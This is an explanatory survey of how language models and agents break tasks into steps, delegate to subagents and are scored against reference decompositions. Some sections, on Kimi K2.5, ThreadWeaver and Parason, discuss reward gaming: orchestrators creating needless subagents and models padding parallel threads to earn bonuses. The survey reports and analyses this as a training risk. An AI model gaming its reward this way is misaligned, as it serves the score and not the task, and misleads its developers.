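*Parrot Mind* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) offers an older explanation of how models learn to solve problems in steps. It proposes that a model's solution consists of a fixed *template* for the type of problem and *content* that varies from case to case. In a word problem with two unknowns, a phrase such as "we have two equations" belongs to the template, and the numbers belong to the content. Replacing the content has almost no effect on the template.

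Yang and colleagues wanted to explain how models can learn to reason from a limited amount of text. A vocabulary of about 10⁴ tokens allows 10²⁰ possible five-token sequences, far more than GPT-3's roughly 10¹¹ parameters. If solutions follow templates, the number of patterns to learn grows only linearly with the number of task types. Templates can also nest, so that the content of one is a smaller template with its own content. A model can then combine subtasks it has learned separately, which reduces the growth from linear to logarithmic.

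This theory explains why models succeed, but it also suggests how they might fail. If the template stays the same when the content changes, a detail that should change the steps may have no effect on them. For example, many shopping problems have the outline "multiply each price by its quantity and add", and a model that follows it could miss a discount on the whole order, though this is a conjecture. Yang and colleagues limit their account to structured reasoning problems, excluding tasks such as chatting and translation.

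Another conjecture is that training text rarely shows how people split unfamiliar problems, since finished work seldom includes the planning behind it. There is some related evidence from agents that operate phone apps. *MobileWeave* (2026) compares an agent that had practised only single functions with one that had also practised tasks with several unrelated goals, and with one whose practice goals depended on each other. The table shows how many failed runs had each problem:

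| Problem | Single functions | Unrelated goals | Linked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted a subgoal | 60 | 12 | 13 |
| Acted on the wrong object | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| Passed on the wrong value | 38 | 33 | 20 |
| Never reached the next subgoal | 126 | 86 | 69 |

Practising several goals was enough to fix most omissions, but the agent needed linked goals to learn how one result is used to produce the next. This supports the idea that a lack of practice causes false independence. The evidence is indirect, because the agent carried out tasks rather than writing decompositions, and the comparison doesn't show what general training text contains. Training can also make decomposition worse, for instance when rewards encourage an orchestrator to split work needlessly.

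### A wrong first reading that later stages inherit

Sometimes the split looks reasonable but gives later stages no way to correct an early mistake. Moghe and Chin (2026) studied this in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, using puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

In Moghe and Chin's pipeline, five copies of a model, the "explorers", look for patterns and summarise them. Five more, the "definers", read the summaries and the original grids, and each writes a program for the rule. A definer may revise a partly successful program once, but it can't have the explorers look again. With the model DeepSeek V3.2, the pipeline solved 57.50% of 400 puzzles with two guesses at each. Revision made almost no difference, since the pipeline solved 56.75% without it. Moghe and Chin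 suggest that picking the best of the five programs already provided most of the benefit. They also saw definers identify that a program was failing and then keep adjusting it without changing the wrong rule behind it.

In one puzzle, the solver has to draw a border around nested shapes, and if the inner shape is a square, the border should be as thick as the square's side. All five definers instead used the larger of the gap between the shapes and the difference between their colour codes. With a special case for single cells, this rule gives the right thickness in all five example pairs. But the new grid has a 4×4 square, for which the correct thickness is 4 and the definers' rule gives 5. The definers had the original grids, so the summaries didn't make the mistake inevitable. Testing the programs on the examples couldn't expose this mistake because both rules fitted every example.

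Moghe and Chin then built a second system in which a definer could call for new explorers up to three times. It solved 67.25% of the puzzles. On the border puzzle, four of the five definers again chose the wrong rule. The fifth asked for a new exploration and suggested that the shape might matter. The new explorers then found the correct rule.

The second system solved 40 puzzles that the pipeline and two single-call methods had all failed to solve. In 30 of them, the definer with the winning program had requested new exploration. Moghe and Chin take this to confirm that wrong first readings were the main remaining problem.

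The figure doesn't establish that. It covers only puzzles that the second system solved and leaves out the 131 it still failed, so it isn't the share of failures due to a wrong first reading. It also doesn't show that the new exploration produced the successes, because Moghe and Chin didn't run the system with exploration switched off. The second system also gave definers more chances to revise their programs, which may have helped. About a quarter of definer runs called for exploration an average of 2.2 times and still reached the step limit without solving a single example pair. The border puzzle shows that a second look can rescue a solution, but how often this happens is unknown.

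### How often models split tasks badly

There is no good overall estimate of how often planning errors occur. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures, which cover 19 benchmarks. Five of the papers deal mainly with planning and constraints, six with tool use and six with long tasks. Planning errors are therefore a common topic, but a count of papers doesn't measure their frequency.

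The review cites results from TravelPlanner, a benchmark of holiday itineraries, on which GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable itinerary only 0.6% of the time. A later reasoning model reached about 10%, and the best system with external checkers reached about 65%. These figures come from old models and measure the success of whole plans, so they don't separate failures caused by bad decomposition from those caused by bad searches or forgotten constraints.

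Newer models make far fewer mistakes when the task is clear. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, 33.5% of GPT-4o's complete plans left out a required subtask, compared with 2.9% of GPT-5's. Logical errors, such as a missing prerequisite or an impossible order, fell from 36.4% to 6.3%. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) reports that 23% of planning turns ended in an invalid plan with the small open model gpt-oss-20b, compared with 4% with GPT-5 mini. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the arithmetic tasks in *OrchestraBench*, it found the right three steps every time.

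Small models may split tasks too finely more often than they omit steps. Aghzal and colleagues found that GPT-5 nano wrote an average of 5.51 subgoals per web task, while the human plans averaged 3.04. It missed 4.2% of the human steps and split 29.5% of them into smaller ones. The human plans had no match for 29.4% of the model's steps, but these weren't necessarily all mistakes. One was a backup search in case the first found nothing, which a careful person might also plan.

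Models also do worse on larger tasks. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), models had to schedule tasks whose dependencies were stated in the text, and their accuracy fell from 96% with five actions to 5% with 100. When the same models only had to translate the text into constraints for a scheduling program, the result was still right 83% of the time with 100 actions. The models could evidently identify most of the dependencies, and failed mainly at working out the schedule. The notation also made a large difference, as their translations into PDDL2.1, a standard planning language, included only about 10% of the dependencies.

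Omissions remain common when a model has to work out what the task requires. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, documents about fictional military crises and asked each to write a brief setting out the tasks, constraints and risks. The best model got 62% of the graded items right. About 60% of the missed requirements were omissions and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, although the method left 28% unclassified. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". Models met 58.1% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33.4% of those they had to infer.

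Some of these omissions are due to the 3,000-word limit, since scores rose without it. No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so it's unclear how much a person would have left out. *EverydayBench* (2026) suggests that the best models have less of a problem with omissions on everyday office work. Cheap models more often left out required items, while for a group that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, two thirds of the deductions on research tasks were for values that the cited page didn't support.

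## Parallel subagents and rewards for splitting work

In reinforcement learning, each attempt a model makes at a task earns a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers can use this to teach an orchestrator when to delegate. But if the reward depends partly on how much the orchestrator delegates, it may learn to split work just to raise its score. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI tried to prevent this when it trained Kimi K2.5 and described its method in February 2026.

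### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

During training, the orchestrator could do each step itself or create subagents to work in parallel. The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents frozen, because a final answer is poor evidence of how each agent performed. The answer may be right even though one subagent made a mistake, or wrong even though most did well. With the subagents frozen, the orchestrator could treat their results like any other tool output and learn only how to coordinate the subagents.

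The practice tasks included searching many independent sources and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would struggle to finish them within the step limit, but the prompts gave the orchestrator no explicit instruction to work in parallel.

The reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ · (creating subagents) + λ₂ · (share of subtasks finished) + (task success)

The first term is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. This can happen because an orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to delegate well may score higher working alone, and so stop delegating. But rewarding the use of subagents creates the opposite risk of *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator delegates without dividing the task meaningfully. The second term is meant to prevent this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete.

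The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end an extra subagent adds to the reward only if it helps with the task. In its announcement of the model, the Kimi Team describes this as encouraging parallelism early and then shifting the focus to task success.

### Counting critical steps

The Kimi Team also changed how it counts steps. An ordinary count adds up the work of every agent, so it makes parallel work look no faster than sequential work. *Critical steps* count only the slowest subagent in each stage:

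CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( *S*main,ₜ + maxᵢ *S*sub,ᵢ,ₜ )

Here *S*main,ₜ is the number of steps (usually one) the orchestrator takes in stage *t*, and *S*sub,ᵢ,ₜ is the number of steps subagent *i* takes in that stage.

Suppose a task needs twelve lookups of one step each. An orchestrator that delegates them spends one step creating the subagents and a final step combining their results. If it does the lookups itself, it doesn't need the final step because the results are already in its context.

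| Division of the lookups | Calculation | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator alone | 12 × 1 | 12 |
| Three subagents with 4 each | (1 + 4) + 1 | 6 |
| Three subagents with 10, 1 and 1 | (1 + 10) + 1 | 12 |
| Three subagents with 4 each, plus 20 idle ones | (1 + 4) + 1 | 6 |

The lopsided split takes as long as working alone, so a limit on critical steps favors balanced splits. The 20 idle subagents neither save critical steps nor add any, so the limit removes one reason to create useless subagents but doesn't discourage creating them.

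### Could trivial subtasks earn the finishing reward?

According to the Kimi Team, rewarding finished subtasks steers the orchestrator toward valid and effective decompositions. The reward does discourage subtasks that no subagent can complete, but a subtask can be easy to complete and still useless. If an orchestrator asked ten subagents to add 2 and 2, all ten would finish, and the attempt would score well on both of the first two terms. The finishing term covers only one of the five conditions for a good decomposition, that each part is answerable. The Kimi Team does not say exactly what counts as finished, so its definition may be strict enough to exclude such cases.

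Task success also gives the orchestrator a reason to delegate useful work, and the loophole earns no reward once λ₂ reaches zero. However, nothing in the reward then discourages harmless extra subagents, so a habit of creating them early in training could persist.

It is unknown whether this happened. The main text of the Kimi Team's report doesn't measure how common spurious parallelism was or compare training with and without the finishing term. It does show that accuracy and the level of parallelism rose together during training. Useful splitting could produce this pattern, but spurious parallelism would also increase the number of subagents.

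Outsiders can't easily settle the question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, which calls the problem "pseudo-parallelism", notes that Moonshot has not disclosed how quickly the weights fall, or enough about its data and experiments for others to reproduce the training. The survey also describes the first term as a reward for genuine speedup over sequential work, which would be much harder to exploit. But the Kimi Team calls the term an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating subagents.

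Kimi K2.5, the trained model, did better when it delegated. On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts from the web, its score rose from 72.7% alone to 79.0% with subagents. It also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, a speedup that idle subagents could not have produced. On BrowseComp, whose questions take many searches to answer, its score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. Most of this second gain may come from subagents relieving the orchestrator's context rather than from how well the work was split, since the model scored 74.9% alone when it could discard old material from its context.

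### A bonus for parallel reasoning

A single model can also split its own reasoning. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this on mathematics problems. At any point, the model can outline several subtasks and work on each in a separate thread. The threads run at the same time, without access to each other's work, and the model then continues with all their results.

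A correct answer earns 1 point plus a bonus, and a wrong answer earns nothing:

bonus = min(0.5 · η, 0.2), where η = 1 − (tokens on the longest path) / (total tokens)

The longest path determines how long the answer takes. If a solution has 10,000 tokens and 6,000 of them are on the longest path, η is 0.4 and the bonus reaches its maximum of 0.2.

The model can also earn this bonus by adding padding. Suppose it could solve a problem with 6,000 tokens in sequence. If it adds a parallel thread with 4,000 tokens of padding, η is again 0.4 and the bonus is again 0.2, although the answer arrives no sooner. The formula gives the same bonus for padding as for necessary work moved off the longest path.

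Lian and colleagues considered this possibility and "did not see clear evidence" of it. They reason that the model had first learned from examples of sensible splits, that a limit of 40,000 tokens per solution discouraged excessive branching, and that the bonus was small and capped, so correctness dominated the reward. They don't report a count of redundant threads, so this is weaker evidence than a measured rate. But the comparison with a separately trained sequential model is reassuring, because padding could not have shortened the longest path. That path averaged 13,200 tokens, compared with 15,100 for the sequential model, and accuracy was almost the same (71.9% and 72.2%).

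One of their experiments suggests how easily this could have gone wrong. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The standard method also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. When all eight answers are right, only the bonuses differ, and dividing by their small spread makes tiny differences in η matter as much as the difference between right and wrong answers usually does. Lian and colleagues left out this division. The table compares the two versions on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

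| Version | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest path | η from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the division | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 0.38 |
| Without it | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 0.20 |

With the division, η was nearly twice as high and the model was clearly better at earning the bonus, but it was slower and less accurate. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the model pursuing the bonus over correctness. The averages don't show whether the extra threads were redundant.

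### Subtasks and trials

Some branches that look redundant are reasonable. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *subtasks*, whose results are all needed, from *trials*, which are alternative attempts at the same problem. To make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, for example, one branch might try to make 4 and multiply it by 6, while another tries 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. The second works, and the answer would be the same without the first, but nobody knew in advance which branch would succeed. Trials are a form of search, so a missing or overlapping trial doesn't make a decomposition spurious the way a missing or duplicated subtask might.

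Trials seem to be very common. Zhang and colleagues labelled the reasoning of nine models on 100 very hard exam questions and found that trials made up 50.6% to 76.1% of the steps that could run in parallel. They had only summaries of the commercial models' reasoning, so the figures for those models are less certain.

Parason's reward has separate terms for the share of tokens in subtasks and the share in trials. Like ThreadWeaver's bonus, they apply only when the answer is correct. An optional further term penalises a long longest path. The results show why that penalty matters:

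| Training | Total tokens ÷ longest path | Longest path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.27 | 14,100 | 78.3% |
| With a subtask reward | 1.75 | 16,600 | 80.3% |
| With the same reward and the penalty | 1.60 | 13,200 | 78.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call the ratio in the second column "acceleration". With the subtask reward alone, it rose sharply, but only because total tokens grew faster than the longest path, from roughly 18,000 to 29,000. The longest path still grew by 2,500 tokens, so the model took longer to answer. Adding the penalty shortened the longest path, but accuracy fell back to about where it started.

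Accuracy rose by two points, so the extra branches weren't necessarily wasted. The subtask reward also helped when time was short. With the longest path limited to 2,048 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.8% before reinforcement learning to 34.7% with the largest subtask reward. The smallest subtask reward made no difference at this limit, which suggests the gain came from the reward and not just from further training.

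### Parallelism rate and parallelism gain

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks, such as downloading sets of files, finding the cause of a software failure and writing long surveys. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or solve the task itself, so it had to delegate. All ten chose their subagents from the same pool of six smaller models.

Gao and colleagues measured parallelism in two ways. The *parallelism rate* is the average number of subagents running at once, ignoring periods when none are running. The *parallelism gain* is

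gain = (total time of all model calls and tool calls) / (actual time from start to finish)

If three subagents work for four minutes at the same time, the rate is 3. If the orchestrator then spends eight minutes combining their results, the rate is still 3, but the gain is only (12 + 8) / (4 + 8), or about 1.7. Waiting also makes the rate higher than the gain, because a subagent that waits still counts as running.

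Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate of the ten models, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the time saved depends on how well the orchestrator structures the parallel work, not just on how many subagents run at once.

Even the gain can overstate the time saved. If the three subagents in the example all run the same four-minute search, their combined time is still 12 minutes and the gain for that stage is still 3, although a single subagent would have finished in the same four minutes. ThreadWeaver's η and Parason's ratio have the same problem, because all three measures compare the parallel run with its own total work, including any duplicated work. Counting critical steps or comparing with a separate sequential run avoids this.

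Kimi K2.5 also had the second-lowest average accuracy of the ten orchestrators, at 32.8%, while GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 50.5%. SwarmBench used a different framework and different subagents from those Kimi K2.5 had trained with, and Kimi K2.5 came second on two of the eight tasks, so the result doesn't establish that its training taught it to create subagents for their own sake.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether subagents help only because they use more computation. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work alone, revising its answer until it had spent as much money as it did when orchestrating subagents. Delegation still did better on three of four tasks. On long-text generation, for instance, it scored 40.5, against 31.3 for the model alone. Some of that advantage may come from the other models in the pool rather than from splitting the work, since the orchestrator could assign subtasks to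 models with different strengths.

### Coding agents with and without subagents

In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues compared three coding agents' performance with and without subagents. Each agent attempted 354 programming tasks twice, once with subagents available and once in a separate sequential run without them. The agents ran on their makers' own models: GPT-5.4 for Codex, Claude Opus 5 for Claude Code, and Kimi K3 for Kimi Code. The 2,124 runs cost more than $20,000.

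The effect depended heavily on the type of task. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved on two of the benchmarks. Each SWE-bench Verified task involves fixing one specific problem in existing software, while LoopsBench tasks require tens of thousands of lines of code.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified, with subagents | Without | LoopsBench, with subagents | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
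| Codex | 71.0% | 71.0% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 83.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Kimi Code | 59.0% | 77.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Across all five benchmarks, Claude Code and Kimi Code solved significantly fewer tasks with subagents, while Codex's small improvement could be due to chance. The gains on LoopsBench are also uncertain because the sample had only 28 tasks, so Claude Code's improvement of 14.3 points amounts to four tasks. But the share of software tests passed also suggests that subagents help more with larger programs. Across the four benchmarks of large tasks, subagents lowered this share by 8.3 points on the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points on the largest.

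Subagents usually made the work slower and increased token use. Depending on the agent, token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high, and average running time increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. In 366 cases, an agent solved a task both with and without subagents. The run with subagents was faster in 102 of these, and at least 20% faster in only 46.

### Seventeen investigators and no program

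In one run, Kimi Code had to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files. It created 17 subagents to investigate different parts of the program's behavior, but assigned none of them to write the new program. The orchestrator waited for all the reports before starting on the code, and time ran out while it was still planning. The result passed 0 of 785 tests. Li and colleagues use this run to illustrate Pseudo-Concurrency, since the investigation ran in parallel but the decisive work did not.

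The run also shows the limits of rewarding finished subtasks. The subtasks were sensible and the subagents returned their reports. Under a reward like Kimi K2.5's, the run would therefore have scored well for creating subagents and finishing subtasks, and only the task-success term would have reflected the failure.

It's less clear that delegation caused the failure. Kimi Code passed an average of only 1.7% of the tests on this benchmark with subagents and 1.5% without them, so it would probably have failed this task either way.

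For a broader picture, Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available. They found 804 coordination problems in 650 of them:

| Area | Problems found | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | 229 | Load Imbalance (166), Pseudo-Concurrency (47), Missing Owner (16) |
| Managing subagents | 233 | Wrong Start, Join, or Result Timing (166), Failure Propagation (42), No Active Main Agent Monitoring (25) |
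| Sharing context | 75 | Unchanged Retry (25), Missing Task Requirements (23), Unsupported Global Completion (18), Missing Interface Contract (5), Overloaded Handoff (4) |
| Sharing files and tools | 267 | Concurrent Writes (213), Shared Environment Contamination (54) |

Li and colleagues classed 154 of the 166 cases of Load Imbalance as Fan-out Budget Exhaustion, the most common single pattern in the study. Claude Code's attempt at tailspin also ran into Load Imbalance. It assigned subagents to ten areas of the program's behavior, then added more to criticise the findings, and at the deadline its program wouldn't build. These 154 cases and the 47 of Pseudo-Concurrency come closest to a count of spurious parallelism in working agents. They don't show that training rewards caused it, and many of the subagents may have done real work at the wrong time.

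Missing Interface Contract is a form of false independence. In one case, a subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". The subtasks looked separate, but both depended on a return format that nobody had specified. Concurrent Writes can arise in the same way, since two subagents that change the same file aren't independent. Giving each subagent its own copy prevents them from overwriting each other's work, but someone still has to reconcile the versions.

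Coordination problems didn't always harm the result. In one run, Claude Code had already finished a program that passed all 39 tests when, near the deadline, it began a ten-minute wait for a subagent it no longer needed. The counts measure how often coordination went wrong, not how many tasks failed as a result.

### When delegation helped

Li and colleagues also examined 131 pairs of runs in which the version with subagents did better, and found three recurring reasons.

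The first is a good division of labor. While rebuilding justext, a tool that extracts the main text from web pages, Kimi Code wrote the central algorithm itself and gave supporting files and checks to eight subagents. Kimi Code passed every test with or without subagents, but using them cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds.

The other two reasons don't depend on dividing the task. Sometimes several agents attempted the same task, much like Parason's trials. Codex and one of its subagents each rebuilt the environment for a programming game called Halite, and Codex combined the better parts of both versions. The result passed 292 of 391 tests, whereas the program Codex wrote without subagents failed to build. In other cases a subagent checked the orchestrator's work and caught a mistake in time. Li and colleagues selected these pairs because delegation had done better, and they ran each version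 only once, so some of the differences may be luck.

A task's size is only a rough guide to whether it will divide well. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) looks instead at the links between the task's parts. In its experiments, subagents tended to help when the links were sparse, while a single agent often did better when the parts were tightly coupled. This fits Simon's account of nearly decomposable systems. The paper's method, SAIGE, creates subagents only at the links where it predicts the task can be divided. The orchestrator still has to find those links before work begins, and the paper warns that wrong predictions can cause failures that are harder to trace.

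## Comparing a decomposition with a reference answer

Li and colleagues found badly divided work by reading more than a thousand runs, which is slow. If a task already has a good decomposition, a program can compare a model's attempt with it. People write or approve this *reference decomposition*, or it follows from how the problem was built.

### How people write references

Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, introduced BREAK, a collection of decomposed questions about databases, images and texts. Each step begins with "Return" and can refer to an earlier result by its number. For "How many female students are there in each club?", the steps are:

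1. Return clubs
2. Return female students of #1
3. Return the number of #2 for each #1

The numbers also define a dependency graph. Step 3 refers to #1 and #2, so the graph has an arrow from each of those steps to step 3. Every step performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting a set, filtering it or comparing two numbers.

Wolfson and colleagues hired 64 online workers who had passed a test by decomposing at least eight of ten questions correctly. To keep the wording uniform, workers could use only words from the question, a list of 66 function words, and step numbers. They produced 83,978 decompositions. Experts checked 500 and judged 97.4% correct, including 3.6% that could have been split further. One rejected decomposition was for a question about which private institutions were founded after 1990. The worker listed the private institutions and the institutions founded after 1990,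 then combined the two lists instead of taking their overlap.

Everyday tasks are harder to standardise. For *TaskLAMA*, Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 of them at Google, such as planning a wedding or installing a light switch, from a to-do app and popular "how to" searches. Annotators wrote down any assumptions, such as "in Italy" for the wedding, and then listed the steps. A separate group drew arrows between steps that have to happen in a certain order. The average task has 7.5 steps, which took about 15 minutes to write, and 6.9 arrows, which took about 19 minutes to draw.

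An expert may approve a decomposition that a second annotator would have written differently. Neither paper's main text reports how often two annotators agreed, but *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement on arrows. Its annotators were given mathematics, logic and science problems with step-by-step solutions, and marked which earlier statements each step relied on. Their agreement was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of these problems came with the steps already written, so annotators who had to choose the steps themselves would probably agree less.

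### Scoring a small example

Suppose the question is "What is the price of 4 pens and 5 notebooks with the discount?", using the prices and 10% discount from the stationery shop. Here are a reference, a model's attempt and a valid alternative, without the word "Return":

| Step | Reference | Model's attempt | Valid alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | price of 4 pens | price of 4 pens | price of 4 pens with discount |
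| 2 | price of 5 notebooks | price of 5 notebooks after #1 | price of 5 notebooks with discount |
| 3 | sum of #1 and #2 | sum of #1 and #2 | sum of #1 and #2 |
| 4 | #3 with discount | (missing) | (not needed) |

The model's attempt leaves out the discount and gives $23. It also adds a false dependency by making the notebook step depend on the pen step. The alternative gives the correct answer, $20.70. It doesn't need to check the total before applying the discount, because the discount is given in the question.

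**Exact match** is 1 if the two decompositions are identical and 0 otherwise. Both the attempt and the alternative score 0.

The other measures use precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's items that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's items that the model has. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

**SARI**, a measure from research on text simplification, looks at which words a decomposition keeps from the question, adds to it and deletes from it:

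SARI = (F1 of kept words + F1 of added words + precision of deleted words) / 3

The full measure also does this for sequences of two to four words, but single words are enough to show how it works. The attempt keeps seven of the nine words that the reference keeps and no others, for an F1 of 0.875. It adds four words, counting "#1" and "#2" as words, three of which are among the four that the reference adds, for an F1 of 0.75. It deletes five words, three of which the reference also deletes, for a precision of 0.6. The average of the three scores is 0.74.

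**Step and arrow scores** are precision and recall, calculated separately for the graph's steps and arrows. All three of the attempt's steps match the reference, but the reference has four, so step precision is 1 and recall is 0.75. Two of the attempt's three arrows are right, and the reference also has three, so arrow precision and recall are both 0.67. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) uses the same formulas to score graphs reconstructed from a model's internal layers.

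**Graph edit distance**, written δ, is the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into the other. An edit adds, removes or replaces a step or an arrow. Ribeiro and colleagues convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − δ / max(steps + arrows in the model's graph, steps + arrows in the reference)

The attempt needs three edits: adding the discount step, adding the arrow to it, and removing the false arrow. The reference has seven steps and arrows in total and the attempt has six, so the similarity is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57.

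The alternative's score depends on whether "price of 4 pens with discount" counts as a match for "price of 4 pens". A strict comparison says no and a lenient one says yes:

| Measure | Model's attempt | Alternative, strict | Alternative, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SARI, single words | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Step precision, recall, F1 | 1, 0.75, 0.86 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.29 | 1, 0.75, 0.86 |
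| Arrow precision, recall, F1 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.67, 0.80 |
| Graph similarity | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

With strict matching, all the graph-based scores rank the wrong attempt above the correct alternative. STREET partly addresses this by setting the similarity to 0 whenever the final answer is wrong. That would catch the missing discount, but it would also give 0 to a perfect decomposition if the model made an arithmetic mistake.

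### Good steps, weaker ordering

Yuan and colleagues found that an earlier scoring method let several of a model's steps match the same reference step, so a model could raise its score by repeating itself. They instead used Hungarian matching to pair the steps one to one, and gave partial credit for steps with similar meanings.

On this measure, a language model given a few examples had an F1 of 40.1 out of 100, and the best variant reached 43.8. The best method based on search queries got 34.8. But a baseline that repeated the name of the task as every step got 34.6, so a method can get most of the language model's score without decomposing the task. Counting shared two-word phrases separated the language model from this baseline much better, with scores of 10.0 and 1.7.

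The model did badly at identifying dependencies between steps. Yuan and colleagues gave it pairs of steps from the reference graphs and asked whether one had to come before the other. It was right 47.5% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 53.8% of the time. Tuning its prompt on the training data raised this to 78.6%. But when the model wrote its own steps, treating them as a plain chain in the order written scored about as well as any method of predicting the dependencies. The model could evidently write steps in a sensible order without being able to identify which steps had to come before others.

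That study appeared in early 2024, and newer models are much better at a related task. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (not the group that compared six decomposition methods), tested nine models on 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, whose answers require two to four facts. In one condition, the models received the reference steps and their answers and only had to draw the arrows. In another, they had to produce the whole graph from the question and some paragraphs of text. The table shows the results for two models from 2025 and an older open one:

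| Model | Arrow F1, steps given | Step F1, whole graph | Arrow recall, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.994 | 0.933 | 0.890 |
| GPT-5 | 0.986 | 0.903 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.899 | 0.834 | 0.612 |

The best models drew almost every arrow correctly once they had the right steps. An arrow here means that answering one question requires the answer to another, which is easier to tell from the text than the order of tasks in planning a wedding. Arrow recall was lower on longer questions, falling from 0.920 with two steps to 0.814 with four for Claude, and from 0.780 to 0.340 for Llama.

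The recall in the last column is lenient because it counts an arrow as found if any path connects the two steps. A model that put all the steps in one chain could therefore get perfect recall even if many of them were independent. Detecting false dependence requires another measure.

Scores can also depend on the prompt. The small model Qwen3-8B left 47.2% of its graphs disconnected because it copied the structure of an example in the instructions. Its arrow F1 rose from 0.81 to about 0.92 with a different format. This is direct evidence of copying, which Xu and Wang's results only suggested.

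Researchers still use step and arrow F1 to evaluate plans that chain software tools together, as in *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026).

### Trained decomposers on unfamiliar questions

Developers can also train a model on reference decompositions. Han and Gardent (2025), in *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, trained copies of Flan-T5-large, a small language model, on BREAK, MuSiQue and a third dataset called 2WikiMultiHopQA. They then tested each copy on all three. The table shows the normalised graph edit distance, where lower is better:

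| Tested on | Trained on BREAK | Trained on MuSiQue | Trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREAK | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MuSiQue | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Each copy did far worse on the datasets it wasn't trained on, and exact match fell to zero in four of the six transfers. The near-perfect 0.02 is less impressive than it looks, because 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions come from a small set of templates.

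Some of the drop is probably due to style. A sub-question like "Where did the Semitic Phoenicians settle?" in MuSiQue would be "Return the region where Semitic Phoenicians settled" in BREAK's format. Exact match treats these as different, and this version of graph edit distance does too to some extent, because its penalty for replacing a step depends on how many words the two versions share. The numbers therefore don't measure how much worse the models became at splitting questions.

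Han and Gardent also had another model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer the sub-questions. This makes it possible to check whether decompositions closer to the reference lead to better answers:

| Questions | Decomposer | Exact match | Graph distance | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREAK | Trained Flan-T5 | 18.5% | 0.21 | 62.9 |
| BREAK | GPT-4o, prompted | 1.8% | 0.37 | 65.8 |
| MuSiQue | Trained Flan-T5 | 16.2% | 0.23 | 58.6 |
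| MuSiQue | GPT-4o, prompted | 0.7% | 0.32 | 63.8 |

GPT-4o's decompositions were much further from the references and still led to better answers on both datasets. Han and Gardent consider exact match a poor measure for prompted models, which haven't learned a dataset's phrasing and can write valid decompositions in other words. The table suggests that graph distance has a similar problem when used to compare a prompted model with a trained one.

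### Right answers with low scores

Wolfson and colleagues measured how often exact match rejects a correct decomposition. They examined 50 predictions in BREAK's standard format from a small model they had trained. Only 24% matched the reference exactly, but another 30% were equally correct. For example, for "How many objects other than cylinders are there?", the reference removes the cylinders and counts what is left, while the model's decomposition counts all the objects and subtracts the number of cylinders.

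People also fail to match references. Ribeiro and colleagues gave experts 100 STREET problems with the correct answers and asked them to write solution graphs. The experts scored lower on algebra and law-school logic problems than on the rest, mainly because those problems have many valid explanations. A model's score on such problems is therefore hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

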